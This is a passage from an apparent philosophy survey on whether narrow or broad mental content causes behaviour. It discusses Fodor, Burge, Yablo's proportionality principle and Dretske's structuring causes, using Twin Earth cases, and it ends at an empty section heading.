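Loar's argument concerns self-knowledge. Suppose that Oscar moves to Twin Earth permanently. At first his "water" thoughts are still about H2O, but after enough years of drinking and discussing XYZ they are presumably about XYZ, though he hasn't noticed any change. If people can tell by introspection whether two of their thoughts have the same content, then the content they introspect cannot be broad, because Oscar's broad content changed without his knowing. Burge replies that knowing what you are thinking does not require being able to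 tell whether you thought the same thing ten years ago. This seems a fair reply, though it makes self-knowledge more limited than we might have thought.

### Descriptions

Suppose that thoughts do have a narrow content. That content could classify the cause of behaviour without being the cause itself. When a man who weighs eighty kilograms breaks a chair, his weight breaks it, and the number eighty only classifies his weight. Supporters of the two-content view can say something similar about narrow contents, many of which turn out to be abstract objects such as sets. But the classification then has to match some property of the brain state that makes a difference to behaviour, as the number of kilograms matches the man's weight.

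The simplest proposal is that a narrow content is a description. Oscar's concept of water might be "the clear, colourless, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here". Twin Oscar has the same description in mind, but "around here" makes it apply to H2O for Oscar and to XYZ for his twin.

However, the description may itself be broad. Oscar presumably relies on experts about what counts as a liquid, and people on some other Twin Earth might use "lake" or "sky" a little differently. We could replace each of these words with a further description, but that description may also contain broad words, and there may not be enough purely narrow words to replace them all.

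Thoughts about particular things raise a different difficulty, which Botterill and Carruthers, in *Content for psychology*, illustrate with a man who hallucinates a cat and thinks "that cat is lost". There is no cat for his thought to be about, and three descriptions that might give its content instead all fail. The content cannot be that the cat in his office is lost, because he could forget where he is and doubt this while still thinking that *that* cat is lost. It also cannot be that the cat over there is lost, because in a hall of mirrors he might wonder whether that cat is over there. A description in the style of Searle, "the cat causing these experiences", avoids both problems, but a small child can think that a cat is lost without having the concept of an experience. Botterill and Carruthers nevertheless defend narrow content by rejecting the assumption that a content exists only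 if we can state it in a "that"-clause.

If a description did prove to be entirely narrow, it would make Oscar's behaviour easy to understand. Someone who wants a drink, and believes that his glass holds the clear liquid that quenches thirst around here, has a good reason to pick it up. But the description specifies only what he believes, not which property of his brain state amounts to having a belief with that description in it, so it leaves open whether his arm moves in virtue of that property.

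### Conceptual roles

Block's proposal in a 1986 article starts from the brain state. A thought's conceptual role is the part it plays in reasoning and deciding, on the way from perception to action. Suppose someone has a symbol in her head, written "\*". When she believes P and believes Q, she tends to form the belief P\*Q, and when she believes P\*Q, she tends to form the beliefs P and Q. We can reasonably conclude that "\*" means "and". Block leaves out causal relations that have nothing to do with reasoning, so if thinking about exams gives her a headache, the headache is not part of the thought's role.

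Duplicates have thoughts with the same conceptual roles, at least if those roles include only what happens inside the body. But roles are less promising as an account of the content of concepts such as water than of "and". If all the inferences that involve a concept contribute to its role, then almost any new belief changes the content of almost all the others. A man who learns that water expands when it freezes would no longer believe what he used to believe about baths. People also make mistakes in reasoning, and it is not obvious that we can work out which inferences they should make from the ones they do make.

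It is also doubtful whether a role is a content. A content should be something that can be true or false, or that at least helps determine when a thought is true, and a pattern of causes and effects does not seem to represent anything about the world. Block himself asked whether narrow content is really content. He was confident only that conceptual role helps to determine content.

I suspect that this proposal is no better placed than the others to explain how content causes behaviour, even though a role consists of causal relations. A soporific pill sends people to sleep because of its chemistry, not because it is soporific. Similarly, Oscar's belief has the role of producing reaching movements, among other things, when he is thirsty, but some neural property of the belief produces those movements.

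Supporters of conceptual roles usually say that a thought's role determines its narrow content, while its causal links to the world determine what it is about. In another objection, Fodor asked what ensures that the two agree. If the role of Twin Oscar's thought pairs it with the proposition that water is wet, the thought is true because of facts about H2O, but its causal links make it true because of facts about XYZ. Jones and colleagues think the solution is obvious and that Fodor himself supplied it. The role should pair the thought with something that yields one proposition on Earth and a different one on Twin Earth.

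### Functions from surroundings to broad contents

Following a 1982 proposal by Stephen White, Fodor defined narrow content in *Psychosemantics* as a function from contexts to broad contents, a rule that assigns exactly one broad content to each context. For the thought that Oscar and Twin Oscar express by saying "water is wet", the function gives the content that H2O is wet when the context is Earth, and the content that XYZ is wet when the context is Twin Earth. A context has to include the place where the thinker acquired his concepts, because otherwise a trip to Twin Earth would instantly change what Oscar was thinking about.

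One complaint is that we can't say what such a content is. Oscar and Twin Oscar do not share the thought that water is wet or the thought that XYZ is wet, and any English sentence we try will have a broad content of its own. Fodor accepted this but suggested that we can still "sneak up on" the shared content by mentioning the sentence that both men would utter. Jones and colleagues go further and propose a notation with brackets, in which someone believes that [water is wet] if she either believes that water is wet or is a duplicate of someone who does.

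The notation works, but it reveals a more serious problem. It implies that everyone who believes that water is wet, including chemists, has the same narrow belief. According to Jones and colleagues, we ordinarily say that an adult, a blind person, a small child and a cat all think that a fat cat is on the mat. Classification by narrow content was supposed to follow causal powers, but these thoughts have very different causes and effects, so a scientific psychologist would hardly want to put them all in one class.

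That problem affects the brackets more than the functions, since the functions for a chemist's thought and Oscar's might yield different broad contents in some unusual context. But Botterill and Carruthers think the functions are too coarse as well. Someone who does not know what Pavarotti looks like may see him on stage and believe that *that man* is fat while denying that Pavarotti is. The two thoughts lead the observer to answer questions differently. They think Fodor cannot separate these thoughts properly, because his functions cover only the conditions under which thoughts are true, not how a person thinks of the things involved.

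Fodor also conceded that a narrow content by itself is neither true nor false. If Lake Superior is full of XYZ, Twin Oscar's thought that it is full of "water" is true and Oscar's is false, although the two thoughts have the same narrow content. This is awkward for Fodor, because he had made being true or false one of the conditions for saving beliefs and desires. He can reply that narrow contents are true or false relative to a context. Jones and colleagues compare this to Senator George Aiken's suggestion that the United States declare victory in Vietnam and bring the troops home.

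It seems fairly clear that a function of this kind classifies an internal state and does not cause anything. In *Collected Papers, Volume 1* (2011), Stich quotes Fodor describing his own view as in a sense a "no content" account of narrow content. That need not be a problem for Fodor if the brain state is the cause. But infinitely many functions assign broad contents to contexts, and most of them have nothing to do with anything in a human head. To explain behaviour, we would need to know how Oscar's brain implements one of them, and we cannot learn that from the function alone.

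### The thought about the beaker

An ingenious method derives something true or false from these functions. Suppose that Oscar looks at a beaker of clear liquid and thinks "that beaker contains water". For simplicity, suppose also that Twin Earth is a way our own planet might have been, rather than another planet. We can then describe three situations in which Oscar is the same inside.

In the first situation, Oscar acquired his "water" thoughts from H2O, and the beaker contains H2O. In the second, he acquired them from XYZ, and the beaker contains XYZ. In the third, he acquired them from H2O, but the beaker contains sulphuric acid. Each row of the table below shows the broad content of Oscar's thought in one of these situations and the truth value of that content in all three.

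| Situation that gives the thought its content | Beaker contains H2O | Beaker contains XYZ | Beaker contains sulphuric acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts from H2O, H2O in beaker | **True** | False | False |
| Thoughts from XYZ, XYZ in beaker | False | **True** | False |
| Thoughts from H2O, acid in beaker | True | False | **False** |

The top and bottom rows are the same because in both situations Oscar's thought has the content that the beaker contains H2O. In the situation for the middle row, his thought has the content that the beaker contains XYZ. The whole table, extended to cover every possible situation, represents Fodor's function.

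The bold values on the diagonal give the truth value of Oscar's thought when we take its content from a situation and evaluate it in that same situation. From top left to bottom right, they are true, true and false. Philosophers call this pattern a diagonal proposition, a term Stalnaker introduced for a different purpose. The proposition is true when the beaker contains the kind of liquid from which Oscar got his "water" thoughts, whatever that liquid is. Oscar in 1750 doesn't know whether he is in the top row or the middle one, so the diagonal seems to capture how he sees things better than any of the rows.

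Unlike Fodor's functions, diagonal propositions are true or false in a given situation. But we have to decide which situations belong in the table. They should all contain Oscar's thought, and Block and Stalnaker argue that there is no good way to say what this means. Suppose we treat the thought as a sentence in the head, and require only that the sentence be there, whatever it means. Then we have to include situations in which it means that dogs have fur, and it will be true in some places where there is nothing like water. If instead we require the thought to have its actual broad content, we exclude the situations where Oscar is like his twin. Requiring it to have its actual narrow content would give the right results, but narrow content is what we wanted to find out.

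David Chalmers adds that diagonal propositions make every thought partly about itself. The thought that somebody is thinking ought to be false in worlds without thinkers, but the table omits those worlds because Oscar's thought does not exist in them.

If Oscar were thirsty, he would reach for the beaker in all three situations. The diagonal proposition is also the same in all three, which counts somewhat in its favor as a cause of his behavior. But we worked it out from the broad contents that his thought would have in various surroundings. It summarizes facts about those surroundings together with his internal state, and it is hard to see it as an additional property that could help move his arm.

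### Epistemic possibilities

Chalmers starts from what a thinker can rule out. When Oscar thinks that the lakes are full of water, he rules out some ways the world might be, such as one where the lakes are dry, but not one where the liquid in the lakes is XYZ. If he found out that he lived in that world, he would conclude that water was XYZ, not that there was no water in the lakes.

To make this precise, Chalmers defines a scenario as a completely specific way the world could be, for all anyone can tell without appeal to experience. A thought endorses a scenario if we should accept the thought as true once we accept that the scenario is actual. The thought's narrow content is the set of scenarios it endorses. David Lewis held a related view. Chalmers's scenarios resemble the situations in the beaker table, but they need not contain the thought, so a scenario without thinkers can count against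 the thought that somebody is thinking. Chalmers can find a thought's narrow content without first knowing its broad content, which makes narrow content at least as basic as broad content.

On the simple version of the view, all thoughts that we can establish without experience have the same narrow content. No scenario excludes the thought that seven is a prime number, and none excludes a theorem that takes two hundred pages to prove. Yet a student who believes the first and not the second will answer examination questions about them differently. Chalmers could distinguish such thoughts by their parts, but then their narrow content would depend on more than the set of scenarios.

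The word "should" in the definition also matters. The set records what it would be reasonable to accept if a scenario turned out to be actual, and a tired or careless thinker may accept something else. It is his actual dispositions that affect what he does. So the set classifies Oscar's state by a standard of good reasoning, and whether the state moves his arm in virtue of whatever makes it meet that standard is a further question. (Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne have raised the more basic doubt whether duplicates share contents of this kind at all.)

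### Newman's objection to the compromise

Newman argues in *The good, the bad, and the irrational* that the ideas behind Fodor's premises contradict each other, and that adopting the compromise would be irrational however many of those premises one finds plausible. If the ideas do contradict each other, there is no point in looking for the right account of narrow content on Fodor's behalf.

Fodor's first premise is in tension with his conclusion. It seems obvious that Oscar reaches for the glass because he believes there is water in it, and this inclines us to accept the premise that thoughts cause behaviour in virtue of their content. But the content we ordinarily ascribe to Oscar's belief is, according to Fodor, broad, and his conclusion implies that Oscar does not reach for the glass in virtue of that content. If the conclusion is true, what seemed obvious is false, and we lose our best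 reason for accepting the premise.

Fodor could answer that common sense was nearly right. A heavy gate is hard to swing open quickly, and most people would blame its weight. Strictly speaking, its mass is responsible, and it would be just as hard to swing on the Moon, where it weighs much less. The mistake is understandable, since mass and weight go together on Earth. Perhaps we credit broad content with the effects of narrow content for a similar reason. Fodor does say that psychologists need a way of classifying mental states that differs from the common-sense one.

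I think this answers the charge of outright contradiction, but it leaves Fodor in a weaker position than before. Physicists have plenty of evidence for mass that does not depend on what people say about heavy gates. Fodor would need similar evidence for narrow content, and his argument provides none, as Jackson and Pettit pointed out.

### Fodor's change of mind

Fodor gave up narrow content in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, explain that he still believed that psychologists must explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, and that thinking is computation. A computation operates on symbols according to their form alone, much as one can put a list of foreign words in alphabetical order without knowing what they mean. But he now held that content is nothing but information, a relation between symbols in the head and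 things in the world.

The form of a symbol is internal and its content is not, so form cannot guarantee content. Fodor compares this to having ears, which does not guarantee having siblings. In 1987 he took cases where the same form has different contents to show that psychologists need a kind of content that duplicates must share. By 1994 he thought psychologists needed only that content and computation go together reliably, in our world and in others with the same laws. Exceptions are acceptable if they are rare and unsystematic, because generalisations in psychology hold only other things being equal.

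Fodor then argued that the troublesome cases are exceptions of this harmless sort. Twin Earth does not exist, and he thought that nothing like it exists in any world with laws close to ours. In other cases, one content goes with two computational states. Oedipus believed that he was marrying Jocasta but not that he was marrying his mother, though for Fodor the two beliefs would have the same content because Jocasta was his mother. Fodor considered such cases rare accidents, because people could not plan successfully if they regularly failed to realise that they were thinking of one thing in two ways.

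Fodor used dollar bills to illustrate how two things can go together without any guarantee. Looking like a dollar bill and being one go together very reliably, because the police catch counterfeiters. Brook and Stainton find it curious that he names no comparable mechanism for content. In the Twin Earth and Oedipus cases he explains only why we don't need one, which they compare to saying that some mechanism keeps elephants off Lake Ontario. They also think he undersold narrow content, which is more than a way to avoid a theoretical problem. It seems to most of us that our thoughts would keep their contents in any surroundings, and we seem to be aware of those contents in a way that is hard to reconcile with their being broad.

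Elms and beeches are a bigger problem for Fodor than Twin Earth is, because many real people, including Fodor, cannot tell the two trees apart. He cannot dismiss their ignorance as merely hypothetical, though he can point out that experts know the difference.

None of this clearly rescues mental causation. If Twin Earth cases never happen, psychologists can safely make predictions from broad content, as a shopkeeper can safely assume that a note that looks genuine is genuine. But the vending machine still responds to the paper and ink, however rare counterfeits are. Jacob (2020) argues in *Coping with informational atomism* that Fodor's later theory deprives content of its expected causal role. Broad content could be reliably connected to the state that moves Oscar's arm and still cause nothing. A philosopher who gives up narrow content but still wants content to be a cause therefore has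 to challenge the claim that only intrinsic properties can be efficacious.

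## The view that broad content is itself a cause

Burge and Stephen Yablo think that Oscar reaches for his glass because of his ordinary belief that it contains water, even though that belief depends partly on what is in the lakes. They accept that Twin Oscar's arm moves in the same way, but deny that this makes broad content causally irrelevant. Burge argues mainly that our best explanations deserve more trust than general principles about causation. Yablo tries to say what a cause has to be like, and argues that broad content can meet that standard.

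### Local causes and broad kinds

This view does not require action at a distance. In *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), Burge accepts that the lakes can cause changes in Oscar's mind only by changing his body, but he argues that internalists use the word "affect" carelessly. The liquid in the lakes also helps determine which belief a given state of Oscar's is, but not by a causal process. Similarly, a man in Leeds becomes an uncle when his sister gives birth in Sydney, without anything having to travel between the two cities.

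Burge draws the same distinction for scientific kinds in *Individuation and Causation in Psychology* (1989). He uses a variant of Putnam's aluminium case in which one of two duplicates lives among things made of a lookalike metal, "twalum". Delić explains in *Burge on Mental Causation* (2019) that neuroscientists would treat the duplicates alike because they classify states by what is inside the body. Psychologists classify states by their content, and only one duplicate has thoughts about aluminium. Both classifications are compatible with all causal processes being local.

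In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) traces the effects of such a desire. Thrifty Theo wants briquets for his grill, though he could not recognise one and does not know that they are made of compressed coal dust. He finds a dealer in the yellow pages, who sells him some. In a community that used the word "briquet" for lumps of something else, Theo's duplicate would have done the same and come home with those lumps instead. Theo, the phone book and the dealer are all physical and interact in the usual ways. Lalor concludes that the causal powers of Theo's desire depend partly on things outside him.

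This answers one bad argument for internalism, but it does not show that broad content causes anything. The mosquito bite on Oscar's arm also has local effects and is classified broadly, but its being a bite does not make the arm swell. Theo's case seems more promising because he ends up with briquets. But Fodor would reply that Theo's duplicate would also have ended up with briquets if we had moved him to Theo's town, so the two desires have the same causal powers.

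Robert Wilson says in *Individualism, Causal Powers, Explanation* that arguments like Fodor's use "causal powers" in two senses. Scientists plausibly classify things by their causal powers if these include powers that a thing owes to its surroundings, as a planet does, while duplicates plausibly have the same causal powers if we leave such powers out. The argument works only if both claims are true in the same sense of "causal powers". In *Against A Priori Arguments for Individualism* (1993), Wilson argues more generally that internalists cannot get a sound argument from the nature of science, properties or causation. Even Egan, who predicts in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* that psychologists will probably classify states by what is inside the head, sees no reason why they must.

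### Explanations as evidence

In *Mind-Body Causation and Explanatory Practice* (1993), Burge defends the view that broad content is a cause by treating successful explanations as evidence about causation. We explain what Oscar does by saying that he wanted water and believed there was some in the glass. Such explanations work well in everyday life, and psychologists and social scientists use them constantly. We even need them to understand physics as a rational enterprise, since physicists draw conclusions because of what they believe. In a later work, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, Burge writes, "Our best understanding of causation comes from reflecting on good instances of causal explanation". If a metaphysical principle implies that these explanations are mistaken, he thinks we should doubt the principle more than the explanations. He adds that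 a serious worry about mental properties would equally threaten the properties that biologists and geologists study.

The argument relies on Burge's view that an event's causal powers depend on the properties we need to describe the patterns of causation that events of its kind belong to. Physicists and psychologists describe different patterns. Physicists may need only physical properties to describe theirs, but those properties account for all of an event's causal powers only if psychological explanations are not causal or do not describe any real pattern. According to Burge, nobody has shown either of these things, and neither is plausible.

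Burge thinks the exclusion worry, that Oscar's belief can't cause his arm to move because his neurons already do, depends on picturing a mental cause as something that gives the arm "an extra 'bump'" beyond the push from the nerves. On his view, psychological causes make a difference without adding a push. If Oscar had thought the glass was empty, he would have left it alone, and this is true even if the neural explanation of his movement is complete.

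That is a good answer to somebody who doubts that beliefs matter at all. It helps less with broad content, because Oscar's brain would also have been different if he had thought the glass was empty. Externalists have to explain what difference content makes when the brain stays the same, as it does in Twin Oscar's case.

Burge thinks that only some relations to the surroundings matter to psychology. In *Other Bodies* he describes Alfred, who believes of an apple that it is wholesome. If we had swapped the apple for one that looked identical but was rotten inside, Alfred's belief would have been false, but Burge thinks its content would have been the same. The swap makes no difference to how we should explain Alfred's actions or judge his rationality. Burge treats water differently because the word "water" in a report of Oscar's belief shows how Oscar thinks of the liquid. We cannot replace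 it with "H2O", since Oscar may never have heard of H2O. In Burge's view, explanations of action rely on words used in this way.

But an internalist can accept that we explain Oscar's action by how he thinks of the liquid and still ask why the lakes should matter more than the inside of the apple. Neither makes a difference to how things seem to him or how his arm moves. Burge can answer that our successful explanations use the concept of water. This shows that we use broad content to explain what people do, but not that we need to.

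Burge replies to Davidson's example of sunburn by arguing that we cannot replace talk of beliefs with talk of brain states. A doctor can identify a sunburn by the state of the skin, without mentioning the sun. But nobody can pick out the brain states that amount to believing there is water in a glass without starting from that content, so a psychologist who wanted to replace beliefs with brain states would not know which ones to choose. This is a good reason to keep talking about beliefs, but the way we identify a cause need not be what makes it effective. A pharmacist may be able to identify a drug only by the label on the bottle, but the drug's effect on a patient does not depend on the label.

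Delić has a different complaint. He agrees with Burge that psychological and physical explanations do not interfere with each other, but he denies that it follows that the properties they mention are both efficacious. To show that, Burge would need an account of causation that suits psychology and is compatible with what happens in physics. He does not give one, and if he did, he would be taking part in the metaphysical debate he wanted to avoid. Jaegwon Kim, the best-known defender of the exclusion argument, had argued similarly in 1998 that we have to choose between metaphysical accounts of how mental causation is possible, not between metaphysics and our explanatory practices.

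This complaint is fair, but it does not refute Burge's view. He could reply that we know that content causes behaviour but do not yet know how, just as people had good reason to think that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone knew how it did. The harder problem for him is that a successful causal explanation can cite a property that is not efficacious, such as being a mosquito bite. Burge needs some reason beyond the success of explanations by belief to think that they are different.

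### Sophie the pigeon

Yablo's answer to the problem begins with an example he introduced in a 1992 article, which the Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells. A pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and nothing else, sees a scarlet target and pecks at it. Did she peck because it was red or because it was scarlet?

Yablo thinks that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to produce the effect and no more than the effect needs. Being scarlet includes too much, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target, and being coloured includes too little, because she would have ignored a blue one. Being red is about right. Yablo's weaker claim is that it is better to say that the red colour caused her to peck than that the scarlet colour did. His stronger claim is that the first statement is true and the second is false.

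Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes the idea precise with two definitions.

- **Screening off:** x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y.
- **Proportionality:** c causes e only if (i) none of c's parts screens it off from e, and (ii) c screens off everything that it is part of.

"Part" has an unusual sense here. If Socrates guzzled the hemlock, his drinking it was part of his guzzling it, because guzzling is a way of drinking. Similarly, being red is part of being scarlet. If the target had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked. Being red therefore screens off being scarlet, so being scarlet violates condition (i). If the target had been coloured but not red, she would not have pecked. Being coloured therefore doesn't screen off being red, so being coloured violates condition (ii).

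The pigeon is also a problem for Newman's condition, which says that a property is not efficacious if a thing has it in virtue of another property that is sufficient for the effect. The target is presumably red in virtue of being scarlet, and being scarlet is sufficient, other things being equal, to make Sophie peck. Newman's condition then implies that the red colour did not help cause the peck. That seems wrong, since Sophie was trained to respond to red. Newman could deny that the target is red in virtue of being scarlet by arguing that being scarlet is just one way of being red. But he would then have to explain why the relation between a belief and what underlies it is different.

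Yablo uses proportionality to defend mental causes against competing neural ones. Suppose a man with a headache winces. He would still have winced if his neurons had produced the same pain in a slightly different way, so his exact neural state includes details that weren't necessary for the wince. Yablo thinks the headache is related to the neural state roughly as red is to scarlet, and that the headache is the better candidate for the cause.

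### Oscar's arm and Oscar's drink

In *Wide Causation* (1997), Yablo extended this defence to broad content. He presented it again in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* (2000), which reuses some material from that article. The results for Oscar depend on which effect we want to explain, as the table shows.

| Change to Oscar's situation | Does he believe there is water in the glass? | Does his arm move? | Does he get water? |
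|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different neurons, same belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same inside, but raised on Twin Earth, with XYZ in the glass | No | Yes | No |
| Same inside, but raised on Twin Earth, with H2O in the glass | No | Yes | Yes |

For the movement of Oscar's arm, the top row supports treating the belief as the cause, because it shows that his exact neural state includes unnecessary detail. But the other two rows suggest that the belief does too. Oscar's arm would still have moved without the belief, as long as he had been the same inside. So his internal state screens off his belief from the movement, and the belief's relation to water seems unnecessary. Fred Dretske illustrated this worry with a brick that breaks a window. The brick may have been made in Hoboken, but that has nothing to do with why the window broke.

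Now suppose we want to explain why Oscar gets water. In the middle row he is the same inside but gets XYZ, so his internal state is no longer enough for the effect. Broad content seems to do better here, but in the bottom row he gets water without having any beliefs about water, because there is water in the glass. An internalist can therefore explain the effect by citing his internal state together with what is in the glass. The advantage of broad content is clearer over a longer period. If Oscar would look for water in the kitchen, then at a well, and then in a shop, his wanting water explains why many different movements would all have led to his getting it.

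Yablo does not want to rely on this second way of describing the effect. In a note to *The Seven Habits*, he accepts that he and his twin do different things when one reaches for water and the other for twin-water. But both of them also reach out, and he wants to show that broad content can cause even that.

### Yablo's reply

Yablo admits that the internal state screens off the belief. He replies that proportionality requires only that a cause not be screened off by its own parts, and the internal state might not be part of the belief.

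Whether Oscar's belief is proportional to its effect depends on what kind of belief it is. Yablo calls a belief thick if it includes so much internal detail that taking away its relation to the world would still leave a complete internal state that would move the arm. He accepts that thick beliefs may violate proportionality. A thin belief leaves the internal details open. Oscar could believe that there is water in the glass because he sees it, because he hears it being poured, or because a friend tells him in the dark. No particular internal state is part of a belief that he could have in all of these ways.

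To rule out thin beliefs, an internalist would need a much stronger principle, which Yablo calls superproportionality. Under this principle, a cause must screen off every other candidate, and no other candidate may screen off the cause. He thinks this is absurdly demanding, and he shows why with an argument he finds in Bertrand Russell. Oscar's brain state moves his arm by sending a signal down a nerve. If the signal had occurred without the brain state, his arm would still have moved, so the signal screens off the brain state. Superproportionality therefore implies that the brain state did not cause the movement. The same reasoning would rule out any cause that occurs before its effect and works through an intermediate event.

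Yablo also estimates how often superproportionality would leave us with no cause. He calculates that if each candidate has an even chance of screening off any other, the chance that none qualifies is 56 per cent with two candidates, 82 per cent with three and 98 per cent with five. The first figure should be 50 per cent, because Yablo treats the candidates' chances of qualifying as independent, but at most one can qualify. The correction makes little difference when there are more candidates. The even odds are an arbitrary assumption, as Yablo more or less admits, but the calculation shows how easily candidates can eliminate each other.

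That could happen to Oscar's belief and his internal state. His arm would have moved if he had been in the same internal state without the belief. It would probably also have moved if he had held the belief but been in a different internal state, for instance because a friend had told him about the water. So each screens off the other, and superproportionality would rule out both. An internalist who uses it to rule out broad content as a cause may therefore have to rule out the internal state too.

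Yablo's test excludes some properties. Being made in Hoboken is part of being a brick made in Hoboken. But if a sponge made in Hoboken had hit the window instead, the window would not have broken, so being made in Hoboken violates condition (ii). Oscar's belief seems to satisfy that condition, at least when he is thirsty and nothing stops him, because he would have reached for the glass however he had come to have the belief.

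However, a thin belief may still have an internal part that screens it off. Many different internal states could amount to believing that there is water in the glass, given the right surroundings. Everybody who has the belief has the property of being in one or another of those states, so this property is part of the belief in Yablo's sense. Twin Oscar has it too, and his arm moves. If this property counts as a candidate, it screens off the belief, and the belief violates condition (i) after all.

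Yablo's examples suggest an answer. He borrows one from W. V. Quine, about a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. A huge range of brain states would count as the cat's wanting to get onto that roof, and Quine calls this range "gerrymandered". No anatomist could describe it in a manageable way, and all the states obviously have in common is their relation to the roof. Similarly, Yablo gets anxious whenever he believes that he is in Paris, and he could think of himself as being there in indefinitely many ways. If a long disjunction of internal states is not a genuine candidate for a cause, no internal part of the belief about Paris competes with the belief as the cause of his anxiety.

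This part of the reply is the most important because it concerns an effect that duplicates share. Yablo's twin would be just as anxious in Twin Paris. An internalist can say that each of the many internal states can produce anxiety by itself, and that their relation to Paris is only a convenient way to group them. To answer this, Yablo has to say that a good grouping is part of what makes something a cause, and not just part of what makes it easy to describe.

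He has two other models of how an extrinsic cause might be more proportional than an internal one. In the first, he wins a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. He would still have won with different questions, or with different facts about snacks and different beliefs to match. His win depended on his beliefs matching the facts, and no list of his internal states captures that match. The second model concerns keeping track of things. Somebody who sees a ball is more likely to catch it than somebody who merely has an accurate experience of where it is at one moment, because seeing the ball lets her follow it as it moves. In Timothy Williamson's example, a miner keeps digging because he knows that there is gold in the mine. If he had only a true belief inferred from a mistake about exactly where the gold was, he might discover the mistake and stop.

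These examples make it plausible that relations to the world can cause success, but they are less helpful in explaining the movement of Oscar's arm. Winning a prize and catching a ball depend on what the world is like, so it is unsurprising that a purely internal state doesn't guarantee them. The miner's persistence is closer to what Yablo needs, but it depends on what the miner is likely to discover later, and a duplicate who made the same discoveries would presumably stop digging at the same moment.

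Yablo has shown that the mere existence of Twin Oscar does not make Oscar's belief idle, but not that the belief moves Oscar's arm, because proportionality is only a necessary condition for being a cause. His stronger claim, that the scarlet colour did not cause Sophie to peck, is hard to believe, because the scarlet light reached her eyes and started the process that ended in a peck. It is much easier to believe that "because it was red" is the better explanation. If proportionality only determines which explanation is better, then Oscar's belief may best explain why he reaches for the glass even though something else moves his arm.

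## The view that broad content explains behaviour without producing movements

A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings has nothing to do with it. The glass would still have broken if she had sung nonsense at the same pitch and volume. Dretske used this example in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), which *Dretske and the causality of reasons* discusses. The meaning of Oscar's belief might likewise have nothing to do with the movement of his arm.

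Burge and Yablo reply that broad content helps cause the movement. Dretske accepts that the brain produces the movement and looks for something else that content can explain. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Gerard O'Brien have made similar proposals. Dretske, the most ambitious of them, wrote that if beliefs and desires are not causally relevant to behaviour, he fails to see "why it would be worth having them".

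### Triggering and structuring causes

If somebody pushes Bonnie's arm, her arm moves, but the movement isn't part of her behaviour. According to *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989), Dretske concludes that behaviour is a process in which an internal state causes a movement. The movement is only the last part of the process. So when we ask why Oscar moved his arm, we are asking why something inside him made it move, not why his arm moved.

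That question can mean two things, which Lockery and Stich illustrate with a friend's garage door. The day gets warmer, a metal strip in a thermostat bends and closes a circuit, and the garage door opens. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause, since it started the process. We may also ask why the thermostat controls the garage door rather than the furnace or the doorbell. The friend may have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out on warm days, or play a joke. Whatever led the friend to connect the wires this way is the structuring cause. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske gives the example of a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the programming are structuring causes.

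Dretske thinks that people who ask for somebody's reasons want a structuring cause. Suppose a duke stands up when the queen enters the room. Her entry triggers his behaviour by making him believe that she has come in. A structuring cause explains why this belief makes him stand up rather than do something else, and Dretske thinks the belief's content is part of that explanation.

### The rat and the light

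Dretske starts with a relation he calls indication. One state indicates another if the two are reliably correlated, as an unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew fast in its fifth year. Indication is not yet representation, because it leaves no room for error. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Colleen's spots mean that she has measles only if she really has measles, but the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same whether or not it is true.

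Dretske appeals to functions to explain how error is possible. A car's petrol gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is in the tank, so it misrepresents the tank if it reads full when the tank is not. The gauge gets its function from an engineer, but Dretske thinks brain states can get functions from learning. Lockery and Stich explain how, using the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food.

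1. A light sometimes goes on in the rat's cage. Some state of the rat's brain, C, occurs only when the light is on. C therefore indicates the light, but at first it does not make the rat press anything.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. When it presses the lever in the dark, it gets nothing.
3. C gradually comes to cause the pressing movement, M. A brain state that had no correlation with the light would not have come to do so, because pressing the lever whenever that state occurred would seldom have paid off.
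4. So C causes M because C indicated that the light was on. According to Dretske, C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and now represents the light as being on. It is a very simple belief.

The rat's desire for food also has a role. Dretske identifies this desire with the rat's tendency to form such a connection when a movement brings food.

After the training, a neuroscientist could in principle trace every step from the light to the rat's eye, brain and paw without mentioning what C represents. That would explain how the light triggers the movement, but not why C makes the rat press the lever rather than scratch itself. To explain that, we have to mention what C indicated during the training. The two explanations do not compete, because they explain different things. The training can be part of the explanation even though it is over, because it changed the rat's brain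 by ordinary causes at the time, much as the friend's decision changed the wiring of the garage.

Lockery and Stich compared this account with what neurobiologists knew about learning. Researchers had found states of the nervous system that vary with features of the environment, and they could produce twitches, scratches and blinks by stimulating particular regions of the brain and spinal cord. Little was known about how rewards connect such states to movements, but other forms of learning seemed to fit Dretske's sketch fairly well. Lockery and Stich nevertheless concluded that he had described a kind of representation that is useful in animal psychology but is a poor model of human belief.

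If the account does apply to people, it has the attractive consequence that broad content seems to make a difference to Oscar's and Twin Oscar's behaviour, even though their arms move in the same way. Oscar's brain state came to cause the movement because it indicated H2O, and Twin Oscar's because it indicated XYZ, so their behaviour has different structuring causes.

This conclusion may not follow, because a state can indicate many things at once. If the tree grew somewhere dry, its wide ring also indicates that its fifth year was rainy. Oscar's brain state likewise indicated both H2O and a clear liquid that quenches thirst. Drinking rewarded him because the liquid quenched his thirst, and XYZ would have rewarded him just as well. So perhaps his brain state came to cause reaching because it indicated a thirst-quenching liquid. If so, Dretske's account gives it a content that Twin Oscar's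 state shares. An externalist can answer that the liquid that quenched Oscar's thirst was H2O, but she then has to explain why its chemistry matters to what he learned.

### Past indication and present content

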